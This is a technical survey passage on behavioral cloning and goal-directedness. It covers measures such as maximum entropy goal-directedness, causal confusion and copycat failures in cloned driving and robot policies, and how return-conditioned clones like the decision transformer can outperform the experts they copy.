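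The system that took the long way round still counts as an agent, because it was unlikely to reach its balloon by accident. The wall-follower's result is less informative than it looks, because the four goals tested did not include "avoid walls", the most natural goal for that behavior.

A system can also be classed as an agent without performing search. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without the program's tree search. Describing the network as a device requires listing a vast number of weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

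The test's result also depends on which device rules are allowed. If they include every possible program, one of those programs is a planner with a goal written into it. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device with a fixed penalty, which limits how strongly the test can favor "agent". Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the experiments by Orseau and colleagues used only small grids.

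### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dropped the device explanations and compared the goal with pure chance. To compute their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the actions to explain and a utility function U over outcomes.
2. For each level of skill, construct the most random policy that achieves that level of utility. For a single choice, this policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play.
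3. Find the β that best predicts the real policy's actions. If the real policy earns more than the model, raise β, and if it earns less, lower β.
4. Subtract the score of a model that guesses uniformly among the |A| actions.

In symbols, with π_β for the model policy:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t) - \log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

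Take a repeated choice between left and right, with a reward for going right, and an expert that goes right with probability p. The model can match any p by adjusting β, so the best model also goes right with probability p. The score per step is

$$p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) + \ln 2 = \ln 2 - H(p)$$

where H(p) is the entropy of the expert's choice. The unit is the nat, which is a bit measured with natural logarithms. An expert that flips a coin scores 0, one that goes right 90 percent of the time scores about 0.37, and one that always goes right scores 0.69, the maximum. Over ten choices, the 90 percent expert accumulates 3.7 nats, so the goal typically makes its choices about 40 times as probable as chance does.

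An exact clone has the same p as the expert and therefore the same score, and a slightly inaccurate clone gets nearly the same score. If the expert flips a coin and its clone goes right 51 percent of the time, the clone scores 0.0002. Since H(p) is also the lowest possible cloning loss, the experts with the highest scores in this example are the ones that are easiest to copy. A one-line script that always goes right gets the top score even though it does no search.

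The measure avoids the trivial result of the earlier subsection only if U leaves out the policy's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since U could reward exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy scores zero for any utility it can't affect, and that acting uniformly at random scores zero for every utility. A policy that reliably avoids a goal scores as high as one that reliably reaches it, unless the score is made negative when the policy does worse than chance.

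They tested the measure on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as they replaced more of a good policy's moves with random ones. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. But when the algorithm could choose the utility function, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal explained that better.

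Rajcic and Søgaard object that there is no natural point at which to stop adding goals that fit the same behavior. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its run fits all three. They conclude that such a score measures only the fit between a formal model and a system, so nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues partly concede this by describing MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. They also warn that MEG covers only the situations the policy visits, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different places.

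A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's return with the best return that its abilities allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best given abilities}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

In the left–right example, a player that goes right 90 percent of the time scores 0.8 if it could go right every time, but 1 if its controls slip in a tenth of cases, because 90 percent is then the best it can do. The always-right script also scores 1. MEG gives the two 90 percent players 0.37 each. Everitt and colleagues estimated abilities from subtasks, such as judging the height of a block from noisy measurements. The language models they tested in spring 2025 took fewer measurements when finding the height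 was only one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. Everitt and colleagues also considered counting repeated measurements as a sign of persistence, but a model stuck in a loop would repeat them too.

### Changing the goal or the route

All these scores describe behavior in a fixed setting, where a habit and a goal can produce the same actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. That definition suggests testing whether the behavior adapts when the experimenter moves the goal or changes what the actions do.

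The table extends the left–right example to four players who press a left or a right button. The scores are MEG in nats per choice, with a minus sign when a player does worse than chance. When the controls are reversed, each button moves the player the other way, and all four players can see the reversal.

| Player | Reward always on the right | Reward on a random side, in view | Random side, controls reversed |
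|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always presses right | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses the button on the reward's side | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Predicts what each button will do, then picks | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first setting, the last three players always press right, so their clones are identical. When the reward moves, the planner would follow it, but its clone might keep pressing right. Testing the clone in the new setting therefore gives evidence about what it learned that its score in the first setting could not.

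Cao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a second environment is so informative. If an agent is optimal with an entropy bonus of known size, and two environments differ enough in how actions change the state, then at most one reward, up to a constant, fits its behavior in both. If a policy keeps exactly the same action probabilities in both environments, the reward log π(a | s) from earlier fits it in each, so this is the only such reward. The only goal that fits a policy that never adapts is therefore to act the way it already acts. This conclusion still depends on assuming a planner. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to any number of environments.

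Robot policies trained on demonstrations often fail such tests. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing that the arm was supposed to pick up, and the arm still reached out and closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and the arm went for the original object in nearly every run.

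An experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) makes it unlikely that a failure like this means the robot can't handle the new object. In one group of tasks, each target object came with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout alone predicted the task. Given an instruction from a different task, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 percent of episodes and the requested one in at most 1 percent. Some of these instructions named another object in view, which the policy reliably picks up in that object's own scene. Another policy, π0.5, depended more on the words. With gibberish instructions, its success rate fell to between 62 and 72 percent, while OpenVLA-OFT's stayed at 97 percent or above.

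Results also vary between tasks. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports success rates for ten policies and variants after the objects had changed places. On one bowl-moving task the rates ranged from 0 to 98 percent, and on another none exceeded 2 percent. A single relocation test is therefore a poor way to judge whether a policy pursues a goal.

A policy can also follow its goal while keeping a habit that doesn't serve it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a marked square. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. In other mazes the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached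 the goal in 99 percent of runs, but picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key.

Moving the goal and blocking the usual route expose different shortcuts. A policy that has learned a fixed location fails when the goal moves. A policy that has learned to head straight for whatever looks like the goal still follows it when it moves, but gets stuck behind a barrier. Getting around the barrier may require moving away from the goal for a while, which is useful only because of the later steps it allows.

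Passing doesn't prove that a policy searches. The lander script needs only three rules to follow its red pad to any position, and a longer script could include a rule for barriers. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behavior, even assuming that a world model guides the agent.

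A tester can make rules an increasingly complicated explanation of the policy's behavior by changing the maze in ways the recordings never covered. Each kind of change the policy handles may require another rule, while a planner needs only an updated model of the maze. A commenter on the essay *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* pointed out that a maze-solver that uses good rules of thumb and one that searches systematically behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing. The most useful test mazes are therefore those where the rules of thumb that fit the recordings lead to a dead end.

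## Causal confusion: when the clone acts on the wrong cue

A clone can predict its expert's recorded actions almost perfectly by relying on a cue that accompanied those actions instead of on what caused them. Researchers call this causal confusion. The mistake causes almost no prediction error on the recordings, because the cue and the cause appear together there. Once the clone acts for itself, its own actions can make one appear without the other.

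### The brake light

Two imaginary clones of the same driver illustrate the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). One clone sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both clones reach a low loss, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, which goes wrong in four steps:

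1. In the recordings, a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes.
2. The light comes on, so the next frame contains a trace of the braking.
3. The driver usually keeps braking for a while, so the light predicts the next action.
4. When the clone drives, the light shows what the clone itself just did. A pedestrian steps out, the light is still off, the clone doesn't brake, and so the light stays off.

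In a causal graph of the example, arrows run from causes to effects. The previous situation and the previous action have arrows to everything in the current frame, including the pedestrian's position and the light. The pedestrian's position has an arrow to the driver's next action, but the light does not. The light still correlates with the next action because both depend on the same earlier moment.

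The clone's mistake is to confuse observing the light with setting it. Suppose the driver brakes in 10 percent of all frames, in stretches that last 20 frames on average. When the light is on, the driver brakes next in 95 percent of cases. If a mechanic switched the light on at random moments, the driver would ignore it and brake in 10 percent of cases, as usual. Causal inference writes the second probability with a *do*:

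$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on}) = 0.95 \qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10$$

Recordings supply the first kind of probability, but the clone needs the second kind once its own actions control the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* points out that recordings alone generally can't identify what an expert would do if placed in a given state. Identifying this requires further assumptions, such as that hidden influences on the expert's actions fade over time.

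### The previous action as a shortcut

The cue is often the expert's last action, which a clone can work out by comparing recent observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem and illustrated it with a car at a traffic light. Suppose the expert waits at red for 50 steps and then drives for 50. A clone that always repeats the previous action gets only one of the expert's 100 actions wrong, when the light changes, so its error rate is 1 percent. But when the clone drives the car itself, it never leaves the light.

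Once a clone has learned to repeat its last action, learning to watch the light lowers the training loss only slightly. A clone that guesses evenly between braking and driving has an average loss of 0.69. One that repeats its last action with 99 percent probability has a loss of 0.056, which is 92 percent of the possible reduction. On the road, this clone would wait an average of 100 steps before moving, and it would be as likely to start on red as on green.

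De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the clone's input. They used two control tasks, MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, as well as the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action was an extra number in the first two tasks and a symbol drawn on the screen in the games. Comparison clones had the same networks and demonstrations, but they got random noise in place of the number, and their game screens had no symbol. As the dataset grew, the comparison clones approached the expert's score. The clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert actions better than the comparison clones but scored lower when they played.

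A standard statistical test would not have revealed the problem in the recordings. It checks whether an input still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. MountainCar's physics is deterministic, so the previous state and action determine the current position and velocity. All three inputs, the true causes and the false one, therefore added less than 0.03 bits of information, and the result would have been that none of them appeared to affect the expert.

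The same pattern appears without deliberate tampering. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving clones in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The clone with history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove a distance of 144.92, against 268.95 without history, and needed more than twice as many interventions. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the training objective doesn't push a network that reads history to drop a misleading cue, because the cue does predict the recorded actions.

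Wen and colleagues looked for direct evidence of copying in six simulated bodies by measuring how well a policy's previous nine actions predict its next one. For the humanoid, the mean squared error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for its clone, so the clone was far more repetitive. The clones were more predictable than their experts in all six cases, and the most predictable clones tended to earn the smallest share of their expert's reward. One clone of a two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same motion and never bent, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

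History can also help a clone. The clones in these tests saw joint positions but no velocities, and in five of the six tasks two frames worked better than one. The experts in both sets of experiments were trained with RL, so neither set shows directly what happens when the expert is a script.

### Cars that stop and don't start

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, cloned a scripted driver. The script drives through a simulated town at 35 km/h, slows to about 15 km/h for turns, slows for pedestrians within 15 meters and stops for any within 5. A search algorithm chooses the route, but the clone receives the turns as instructions, so it only has to copy the driving rules.

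The clone receives a camera image and its own speed. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary for the next tenth of a second, whatever made it stop. Low speed therefore predicts "no throttle", and a clone that relies on speed can stop and then fail to start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. The table gives results in percent for clones trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving, in towns without other traffic.

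| | Training town, 10 hours | Training town, 100 hours | New town and weather, 10 hours | New town and weather, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 97 | 96 | 91 | 55 |
| Ran out of time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 42 |
| Crossed traffic lights on red | 47 | 27 | 64 | 78 |

More data made the clone better at stopping for red lights in the training town, but in the new town it made the clone run more red lights and run out of time ten times as often. So the clone's stops no longer depended on what made the script stop, and the problem wasn't excess caution. Codevilla and colleagues also found that more data led to more episodes in which the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

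Chance in training also affects how a clone fails. Two clones trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds failed differently in dense traffic. One crashed more often, and the other tended to stop when there was no danger.

### Scripted robots with unlimited data

All the driving data came from one town, so a lack of variety might explain these failures. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, October 2026) studied clones of scripts that can generate unlimited demonstrations. Its benchmark, OCBench, has 28 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as moving blocks or transferring disks between pegs. In each episode the script draws random waypoints for phases like grasping, lifting and carrying, and joins them with smooth curves. It also varies its speed and grip, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. The script is a non-optimizing expert because it draws a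 path at random instead of comparing paths, although Park and Levine normally trained only on successful episodes.

The simulator generates up to 200,000 steps per second. In the experiments with unlimited data, 25,000 new episodes replaced the old ones after every 100,000 training updates. This distinguishes problems caused by too little data from problems that more data can't fix.

#### History

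On two tasks, clones that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely despite the unlimited data, while clones that executed chunks of 25 actions did well. This may be because the current state doesn't show which waypoints the script has drawn. When Park and Levine made the script draw a new path at every step, so there was no earlier choice to infer, the difference between the two kinds of clone shrank but didn't disappear.

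Clones that also saw the previous 24 states, about half a second of history, could do worse at the task, even though past movements contain hints about the path. They fit the script better, with lower training loss and a smaller squared difference between their actions and the script's. Overfitting can't be the reason they did worse, because fresh data kept arriving.

Park and Levine suggest two explanations and don't choose between them. The clone may be copying its previous action, or a longer input may have more ways to differ from anything in the recordings, whatever cue the clone uses.

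Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *BPP*. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot enters the password 1112134 on buttons that change places between episodes, so it has to remember how many it has pressed. They trained the network to output this count as well as imitate the expert. The count became more accurate on expert recordings, but on the clone's own runs it was right only 18 percent of the time, and the clone's success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. Although the count is what the policy should track, the network apparently learned to infer it from details of the expert's histories that were missing from its own.

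If this is right, even a million more episodes from one script may not help, because they may contain few histories like those of a clone that is performing badly, but more varied data might. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested a real robot on a mug-swapping task, using demonstrations from several people with different strategies. They found that as they added demonstrations, a clone with plain history eventually caught up with their improved method.

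#### The same information in different units

Another experiment, also with unlimited data, changed only the scale of the inputs. Park and Levine first gave every input the same range, then multiplied the position coordinates by 0.1 or by 10. They also tried hand-chosen scales. Every version contained the same information, and the clones had almost identical losses on training and validation data, but their success rates differed greatly.

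To see where the clones differed, Park and Levine took states that the clones reached in a disk-moving task, had the script draw a new path from each one, and compared its action with the clone's. The clones did behave differently in these states, and the difference between the clone's action and the script's predicted success better than the validation error did. The measure is imperfect because the script might have drawn another path that was just as good.

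Park and Levine are relatively confident that the clones differ because input scale changes how a clone generalizes to states outside the recordings. They suggest, for example, that a clone that relies on the object would generalize better than one that relies on its own joint angles, but this is a guess because they didn't measure what each clone relied on. Still, neither missing information nor missing data can explain the differences.

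#### Overfitting that helps

In a third set of experiments, Park and Levine returned to fixed datasets of 10,000 to 50,000 episodes. Engineers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise, because the network is then beginning to memorize. On two tasks, clones stopped at that point were much less successful than clones trained longer, even though the held-out loss kept rising.

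Training on a larger dataset could also give slightly worse results than training on a smaller one. Codevilla and colleagues had attributed a similar result to bias in their driving data. Park and Levine drew both datasets at random from the same script and repeated the comparison with four independent samples of each size, so a difference in the kind of data can't explain their result. Worse results from more data are therefore weaker evidence that the data were biased, although the stalled cars are separate evidence for the inertia problem.

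Limited capacity isn't enough to explain the reversal either, because networks four times as large also showed it. Error in the actions themselves matched success more closely than the training loss did, but it still didn't reflect all of the improvement or explain the reversal.

The remaining hypothesis is that an overfitted clone follows the stored motion that best fits its situation. Staying close to that motion could keep the clone away from states where small errors build up. Park and Levine have only indirect support for this and leave a proper test to later work. If they are right, such a clone succeeds by retrieving a motion that worked before, much as the clone in the maze might replay memorized turns, and does not need to compare outcomes.

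Success also kept rising as networks grew to about half a billion parameters, even on basic tasks where they received exact positions instead of images. So the best clone of a script may be a very large network, and training won't necessarily recover the few rules the programmer wrote.

### A different target, or no target

A clone that acts on the wrong cue can end up pursuing something its expert did not. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. "Reach for the cup" and "reach for the spot beside the bowl" fit every demonstration equally well. When the researchers trained robots with existing methods, some focused on the bowl and could no longer make coffee when the bowl was gone. If the bowl were only moved, a clone like this might follow it, much as the lander script would follow red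 paint into a crater.

A copycat has no such target. One task in *BPP* was to put two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl. A clone with history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or went back for more after grasping some. No goal involving marshmallows explains this behavior, which makes sense only as a replay of the order of events in the demonstrations.

An expert with an explicit target can still produce a clone without one. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the heater on for 30 minutes, then off for 30, and a clone receives the temperature, the setting and the heater's state once a minute. A clone that only repeats the heater's last state would match the thermostat 58 times out of 60, so in the recordings the goal "keep it at 20 degrees" would seem to fit this clone as well as an accurate one. If they controlled the heater, the accurate clone would keep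 the room near 20 degrees, but the copying clone would leave a running heater on and the room would keep getting hotter.

This risk depends on how well the expert's past actions predict its next one, and has little to do with whether the expert optimizes. If a player rolls dice for every move, its last move doesn't help predict the next, so a clone gains nothing by copying it. A script that holds the same setting for long stretches is much riskier to clone. If the script's rule is to carry on as before unless something changes, its last action does partly cause the next one, which makes the clone's mistake harder to spot.

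These failures also differ from learning the wrong goal under RL. RL training rewards a policy for reaching something that happened to coincide with the intended goal, so the policy has to be good at reaching it. Cloning doesn't reward a policy for reaching anything, so a clone that acts on the wrong cue need not bring about any particular outcome.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to cover the dashboard, but that requires knowing which input is misleading. If the expert is a script, an engineer can read the code to see which quantities it uses. This is harder if the expert is a person, and researchers have tried several ways of finding out.

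In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator. An extra term in the loss rewards the network for being most active in the parts of the image where the person looked. The clone doesn't need gaze data after training. The method's gain over plain cloning was about 179 percent larger than the next best method's in the games, and 76 percent larger in driving. The method assumes that people look at what matters to their decision, but the researchers acknowledge that people also get distracted.

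Dai and colleagues instead let teachers attach markers to the relevant objects and explain in words what they were doing. Robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with existing methods, especially in new versions of a task, and the teachers needed fewer demonstrations and less time overall.

Other methods change what the network takes from its input. Codevilla and colleagues trained their driving network to also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely on visual signs such as a clear road instead of the speedometer. In an empty new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent, though some cars still stalled. Sobol Mark and colleagues used a vision-language model to pick out key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, and gave the clone only those moments and the current image. Across four tasks on a real robot, its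 average success rate was 54 percent, compared with 13 percent with unfiltered history and 14 percent with no history.

Wen and colleagues trained a second network to predict the expert's previous action from the clone's internal features, and trained the clone to make that prediction fail. The second network also received the next action, so the clone could keep any information the two actions shared. Combined with a penalty on excess information, this training raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780. For the humanoid, the reward rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963, and the method did not significantly improve results with image inputs.

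Their results also show that the cloning loss can be a poor guide to reward. In Hopper, a version without the penalty had about ten times the plain clone's error in predicting the expert's next action, but it earned a reward of 683, more than twice the plain clone's.

De Haan and colleagues test directly, by experiment, which inputs cause the expert's actions, which none of these methods does. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every possible set of causes. With 30 inputs, that is about a billion policies. They then choose among them in one of two ways.

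One way to find the true causes is to run the policies, ask the expert what it would do in the states where they disagree most, and keep the set of inputs that best predicts its answers. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes and beat DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Querying the expert didn't help in the Atari games. The approach suits scripted experts well because a script can supply an action for any state with little computation, as Park and Levine's did when they measured the clones' errors.

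The other way is to let the policies act and favor the sets of inputs that lead to higher returns. In MountainCar and Hopper, this took only tens of episodes and brought the clones' performance close to that of clones that never saw the previous action. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched the performance of clones given the same compressed images without the misleading symbol.

Choosing by return assumes that the expert's real reasons for acting also lead to good results, which may not be true of a script. Suppose a scripted car brakes for every billboard. A clone that can't see billboards might get through town faster, in which case choosing by return would discard them as a distraction, even though they do cause the script's braking. The resulting clone would drive better than the script but imitate it less accurately.

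## How a clone can outperform its expert: averaging, conditioning on results, and copying a learner

An accurate clone scores about as well as its expert on every goal. To do clearly better on some goal, a clone has to depart from its expert's behavior in ways that suit that goal, and something has to select those departures. Always taking the clone's most likely action can select them by removing the expert's rare mistakes. Including rewards in the recordings can also select them, because the user can then request a high reward. Copying an expert that is still learning works differently, because an accurate clone then improves the way its expert did.

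### Averaging out mistakes

A clone outputs probabilities, and the user decides how to turn them into actions. Sampling from them directly reproduces the expert's mix of actions. Sampling at a temperature τ below 1 favors the likelier actions, because it first raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the expert goes left at a fork 70 percent of the time, the clone does the same at τ = 1, but it goes left 84 percent of the time at τ = 0.5 and almost always when τ is near 0. If the prize is on the left, lowering τ raises the clone's average score from 0.7 to nearly 1 without further training.

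In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study when a model can outperform every expert in its training data. They assume unlimited data and experts who all label the same situations equally often. At temperature τ = 1, the clone's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is also an average and can't exceed the best expert's. At a low temperature, the clone can outperform the best expert, for example if a single expert acts optimally apart from random slips, or if several experts are good at different things.

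Suppose every chess position has ten legal moves, one of them right. One player is perfect in openings and moves at random in endgames, and another does the reverse. If half the positions are openings, each player finds the right move 55 percent of the time. In the pooled recordings of any position, the right move has a 55 percent probability and each wrong move has 5 percent. A clone that samples from these probabilities does no better than either player, but one that always plays the most likely move is always right.

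Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess with three transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained each one to predict the text of games from the online server Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1000 for the first network, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The networks were given no board, rules or player ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500.

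Lowering the temperature raised the weakest network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also played Stockfish's preferred move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. These results fit the idea that low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders.

To explain the 1500 network's result, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player with noise added, but a 1500 player does not play like a noisy 2000 player. As expected under this explanation, the higher-rated group's moves varied less in common positions. The comparison had to leave out most middlegame positions because they occur only once.

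### Mistakes that most experts share

A vote removes only the mistakes that experts make separately. If most players overlook the same tactic, the wrong move is the most likely one, and lowering the temperature makes the clone play it every time. At the fork, if the prize is on the right, the clone's score falls from 0.3 to 0. The optimization in this method comes from the players. They were trying to win, so their good moves agreed more often than their bad ones. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that people could not.

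A clone can also outperform a scripted expert in this way. Suppose the lander script fires its thrusters at random in a tenth of its steps. If the clone always takes its most likely action, it drops the random firing and keeps the programmer's rules, so it lands better than the script did. In a long task this may not be enough because, as Sriraman and colleagues noted, the recordings may contain few of the states that an expert without slips would reach.

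A random player has no majority move for a clone to find, but a real clone never matches even odds exactly. If it gives "north" 25.2 percent on every square and the other three directions slightly less, it walks north every time at a temperature near zero. It would look like an agent with a destination and get almost the highest possible score for going north. The limit on an accurate clone's score covers only a clone that samples its actions, so it doesn't apply here. This apparent goal is an accident of training, and another training run might produce a clone that walks south. If the favored direction varied from square to square, the clone might walk in circles.

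### Requesting a result

If recordings include rewards, training can use them without changing the cloning loss. The best-known method comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. It works as follows:

1. For every step of every recorded episode, add up the rewards from that step to the end. This sum is the return-to-go, R.
2. Write the episode as a sequence: R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, and so on.
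3. Train a transformer to predict each action from the recent part of the sequence before it, including the return-to-go at that step.
4. To use the network, enter a desired return and the first observation. Carry out the action it predicts, subtract the reward received from the desired return, and repeat.

During training, the return-to-go is the total reward that followed in the recorded episode, so the network learns what the expert did in episodes that went on to produce a given return. In use, the user replaces this observed value with the return they want.

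Other kinds of result can serve as the label. *RvS* (2021) describes a common framework in which the label is either a state the expert reached later or the expert's average future reward. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several returns at once, so a user can request a value for each objective.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with an expert that does no optimizing, a walker that moves at random for 10 steps on a graph of 20 nodes. Each step subtracts one point from the walker's return until it reaches a goal node, so a higher return means a shorter path. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer on 1,000 of these walks. In this example the network also predicted the returns, and they multiplied its probability for a path of length k by (11 − k)¹⁰. This made a two-step path about 58 times as likely as a five-step path if the network had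 given the two equal probability. The network then generated moves to match the return, and its paths were nearly as short as possible. About 16 percent of them were not part of any recorded walk, so the network had joined pieces of different walks.

The walker produced a variety of walks without aiming for the goal node. The researchers introduced the optimization at two points, first when they scored the walks and then when they favored high scores.

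A second experiment measured how much this kind of selection adds. To get a reward, an agent has to pick up a key in one room, pass through an empty room and reach a door in a third. All the training episodes consisted of random actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | 1,000 random episodes | 10,000 random episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Clone of all episodes | 1.4 | 1.6 |
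| Clone of the successful episodes only | 69.9 | 95.1 |
| Decision transformer | 71.8 | 94.6 |

Cloning all the data produced a policy that did about as well as random play or slightly worse. Discarding the failures and cloning the rest worked as well as the decision transformer, so the improvement came from selecting by result, and either method of selecting was enough.

On a set of simulated robot tasks, Chen and colleagues again found little difference between the decision transformer and clones of the best tenth of the data. The decision transformer averaged 56 points and those clones 57, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Clones of all the data averaged 40. The decision transformer did better when data were scarce. In the Atari game Breakout it scored 267, compared with 29 for a clone of the best tenth, probably because the weaker episodes still contain information about how the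 game works.

### What a request does at a fork

With enough data, the loss is lowest when the network gives each action the probability that the expert took it, given the state and the return that followed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, apply Bayes' rule to this probability. If π is the expert's policy, then

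$$\pi(a\mid s,R) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,P(R\mid s,a)}{P(R\mid s)} \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\,P(R\mid s,a)$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so it affects only the scale. The first factor is how likely the expert is to take action a. The second is how likely the expert is to end up with return R after taking action a and then acting as usual.

Suppose that an expert picks each branch of a fork half of the time. It goes on to succeed in 20 percent of cases after going left and in 5 percent after going right. If the user requests success, the probability of going left is

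$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2 + 0.5\times 0.05} = 0.8$$

The clone still goes right 20 percent of the time because 20 percent of the recorded successes went right. That share also depends on how often the expert chose each branch. If the expert had gone left only 10 percent of the time, the clone would go left 31 percent of the time and usually take the worse branch.

How often the clone then succeeds depends on why the expert failed. If the failures came from chance events in the world, such as a bridge that sometimes collapses, the clone succeeds 17 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the expert and 20 percent for always going left. If the world is a fixed maze and the failures came from the expert's own random turns, an ideal clone succeeds every time, even after going right. The request for success also applies at every later junction, and since no recorded success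 followed a turn into a dead end, the formula gives such turns zero probability.

Repeating the selection would make it a simple form of RL. Engineers could let the clone act in the world with the collapsing bridge and train a new clone on its successful episodes, then repeat the process with the new clone. Each round would multiply the odds of going left by four, raising the probability from 50 percent to 80, 94 and then 98.5 percent. A decision transformer trained once on fixed recordings goes through only the first round.

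### Lucky results

Suppose a player can take a safe payment of 1 or accept a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and loses 20 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 on average. If a user requests a return of 10, the clone always gambles, because only gambles produced a 10 in the recordings.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, attribute the failure to the selected episodes, in which gambles always pay off. No policy could achieve that in the real environment. Requesting a lower return doesn't necessarily help. In their example, a player chooses at random among three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles, one of which pays 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. A clone with a requested return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time, so it averages −0.17. More recordings wouldn't change this, because the calculation already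 assumes unlimited data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case in which no request works well. In it, a good action succeeds 99 percent of the time and a bad one 1 percent of the time, but the expert takes the good action only once in a hundred tries. Each action therefore accounts for half of the recorded successes, so a clone asked for success picks the good action only half of the time.

These errors also occur in less artificial settings. Paster and colleagues trained a decision transformer on 5 million steps of a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. At its best setting, the model won 57 percent of games, and it did no better when trained on all the data than on a twentieth of it.

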